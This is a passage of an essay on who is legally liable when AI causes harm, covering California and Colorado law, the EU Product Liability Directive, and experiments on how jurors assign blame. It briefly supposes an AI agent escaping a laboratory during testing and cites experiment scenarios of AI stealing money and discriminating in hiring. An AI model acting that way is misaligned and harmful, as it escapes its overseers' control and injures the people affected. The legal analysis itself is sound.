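The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* is a little at odds with the law's purpose. It describes a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and infers how to produce outputs from "explicit or implicit objectives". In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) traces similar wording to a 2023 change in the OECD's definition, which had previously called the objectives "human-defined", and argues that such definitions hide the people who build AI. In California this probably makes no legal difference, because the next sentence of the law names developers,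 modifiers and users as possible defendants. It is unknown whether the wording would influence a juror.

### Dividing fault between companies in Colorado

Colorado's law covers automated systems that help make important decisions about people, such as those on jobs, loans or health care. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 law that never came into force (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If such a system leads to illegal discrimination, courts divide the fault between its developer and the company that deployed it. They assign none to the system itself, so neither company benefits from blaming the algorithm.

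Under Colorado's new AI law, developers are responsible only if the deployer, their customer, used the system as intended, according to a Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. Developers must also tell deployers about intended uses and known limitations, which gives developers a reason to describe the intended uses narrowly. But neither developers nor deployers can shift responsibility for discrimination claims by contract, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

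Enforcement may be lenient at first. According to the summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the law creates no new right for individuals to sue. The attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must give companies 60 days to fix any fixable violation. The attorney general's office also plans to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that such a promise isn't binding.

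The law also gives people a right to a plain-language explanation within 30 days of an adverse decision. If they react like the participants who read about Taylor's rejected job application, an explanation that gives an ordinary reason will hardly change whom they blame.

### The EU's liability without fault

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) goes furthest in making a machine's independence irrelevant to liability. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Software now counts as a product, including AI that runs in the cloud. Its developer counts as a manufacturer, as does any other company that sells the system under its own name. Free open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

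A victim has to prove that they suffered damage, that the product was defective, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect.

The preamble addresses the responsibility gap almost directly. If a company builds a product that can "develop unexpected behaviour", it is still liable for any resulting harm. Normally a manufacturer can escape liability if the defect probably arose after the sale, but not if the cause is software it still controls, for example through updates. So the manufacturer in Matthias's elevator example could not use the fact that the elevator changed its own settings after installation as a defence.

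The manufacturer would have another defence, though, if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Its own knowledge is irrelevant, so it can't benefit from skipping tests. Carro and Lagnado's participants similarly blamed a developer that tested too little about as much as one that ignored its test results. Countries may drop the defence. Finland excludes it and Germany keeps it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

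#### Proving a defect in a system nobody can explain

The European Parliament and Council took the view that manufacturers know far more about their products than the people whom they injure. The directive makes up for this in stages:

1. A victim with a plausible claim can have the court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and to present it in an understandable form.
2. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It does the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned.
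3. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The court then presumes the rest.

The manufacturer can try to rebut each presumption. The victim doesn't have to explain how the AI works, or even why its workings make the case hard to prove. The manufacturer's expertise gives it an advantage, which the court has to offset.

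#### Other people's mistakes

Under the directive, a mistake by a third party, such as the system's user, does not reduce what a manufacturer owes the victim. Had the directive governed the Florida Autopilot case and the court found the car defective, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation instead of a third of it. Tesla could then have tried to recover some of that money from the driver under national law. A court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the victim was also at fault.

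The preamble also treats some user carelessness as the maker's responsibility. Foreseeable use includes mistakes that come from "a lack of concentration", and warnings alone can't make a defective product safe. Participants mostly held Robyn, the daydreaming driver, responsible, but a court applying the preamble might ask why the car depended on constant attention.

#### What the directive leaves out

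The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination, privacy breaches or purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

Most of the cases in the blame experiments would therefore fail under the directive. AeonTech's hiring algorithm discriminated and Henry's AI stole money, and the directive covers neither kind of harm. Of Nguyen and colleagues' four lawsuits, only the one over a diet that put a man in hospital clearly involves damage it covers. Even there, the company could argue that a diet plan is information, which the directive does not treat as a product.

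A manufacturer is also not liable for a product that it has neither placed on the market nor put into service. The directive may therefore not cover an agent that escapes from a laboratory during testing.

The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims that depend on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive would have helped victims obtain evidence and let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its AI did. In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. One of the Greens wanted it to cover testing and development too. Centre-right members replied that the EU's AI Act was enough.

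#### Whether countries are ready

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the product directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October. According to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026), Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament on 4 December.

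Delay matters because victims generally can't rely on a directive itself when they sue a private company. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial update, or substantial changes from an AI's own learning, can make an old product count as a new one.

### Whom laypeople expect to pay

Ordinary people seem to want makers to pay much of the damages. In *Who Should Pay When Machines Cause Harm?* (2023), Lima and colleagues asked laypeople what legal damages they would expect. According to Nguyen and colleagues, respondents held both developers and users responsible but expected developers to pay more.

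That does not mean they blamed developers more. People may expect a company to pay because it profits from the product or because it has more money, though research by Hans, which Nguyen and colleagues also cite, found no support for the simple idea that jurors make companies pay because they are rich. Jurors held companies to a higher standard of conduct than individuals. They were also more suspicious of injured individuals, and this suspicion could help explain why some mock jurors moved an AI's share of the fault to the victim.

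### Where expertise could change a verdict

The experiments give only weak support for the idea that jurors who understand AI would be harder on its maker. Tsumura and Yamada's more knowledgeable participants held developers more responsible, but Petersen and Almor's more experienced students did not hold the company more responsible. Whether a jury of engineers would award higher damages against a company is conjecture.

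Judges without juries decide most civil cases in the EU, but the experiments on blame for AI have mostly recruited members of the public. Under the product directive, a judge has to decide whether a case is too technically complex for the usual standard of proof. A judge who knows little about AI might find every such case too complex, or might accept a manufacturer's assurance that the evidence is clear, though both possibilities are guesses.

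**Expert witnesses.** In American federal courts, judges admit expert testimony only if it more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. In the studies about Taylor, evidence of discrimination increased blame for developers, but an explanation of how the system had learned did not. An expert who shows that the company skipped a cheap test will therefore probably influence jurors more than one who explains neural networks. But participants in these studies never heard a second expert argue that the test would have been useless, as jurors in a real trial would.

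Nguyen and colleagues' experiment suggests that telling jurors an AI cannot be at fault does not reliably shift its share of the blame to the company. A judge could add that the company answers for whatever its AI does, or could ask jurors to decide what the company should have done before they consider anyone else. The second instruction would follow the Path Model, but nobody seems to have tested either instruction.

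**AI literacy.** The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required companies that provide or deploy AI to make sure their staff understood it well enough. In 2025, the Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage training. Training may well prevent accidents, but there is little reason to expect it to change whom people blame. Hou and colleagues' participants ranked the responsible parties almost the same way before and after reading several pages about language models. A court or a colleague might still blame a trained employee more and the maker less, because the employee has fewer excuses for trusting a bad recommendation. This is conjecture too, although experienced users in several studies did tend to blame other users.

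### For and against strict liability

Strict liability is attractive partly because it requires no finding of fault, so the verdict should depend less on how people see the machine. When Bigman and colleagues asked about a lawsuit that depended on intentional prejudice, participants thought a company less liable if an algorithm had discriminated than if a person had. Jurors have less reason to make that distinction under a rule that doesn't require intent, though no experiment has directly compared the two kinds of rule.

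The economist Steven Shavell set out another argument, based on incentives, in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). If companies pay only when they are careless, a careful company has no financial reason to sell less of a product that remains dangerous. Suppose an AI product is worth €600,000 a year to its maker and customers, but causes injuries to bystanders that cost €1 million a year, however carefully the company builds it. A careful company could keep selling it under a negligence rule, but strict liability would make the company pay for the injuries, so it would lose money and stop.

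The same example shows why critics fear that strict liability will keep useful innovations off the market. Suppose the product also saves other people €700,000 a year in ways that the company can't charge for. Its benefits now exceed its harms, but strict liability still drives it off the market. The German chambers of commerce objected more generally, calling the extension of product liability to software and AI a central risk for German industry and warning of damage to competitiveness and innovation (DIHK, 2025). They also worried about trade secrets and paperwork. DIHK lobbies for the companies that would pay, and its warnings are predictions, not measured effects.

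The EU's rule is milder than the one in the example because it covers only defective products. A manufacturer owes nothing for accidents if the public could not reasonably expect the product to be safer. This protects makers of useful but imperfect products, but it brings back arguments about what a company could have done. In a case like the one about Autopilot, a European court would have to consider much the same evidence about safer designs to decide how much safety drivers were entitled to expect.

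Another objection is that makers can't control what users do. It is strongest for general-purpose chatbots, which people use for everything from diets to bank transfers. Negligent users who get hurt may receive less compensation under the directive, so users still have some reason to protect themselves. They have less reason to protect bystanders if they expect the manufacturer to pay, unless the manufacturer can recover the money from the user.

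The change may affect small developers most. Januschewsky, who builds software alone and was about to test an email app with its first outside users, thinks the directive matters more to businesses like his than the AI Act does. A large company can spread the cost of one serious injury over millions of customers, but a one-person business would need insurance, and its insurer would have to estimate how often the software will go wrong.
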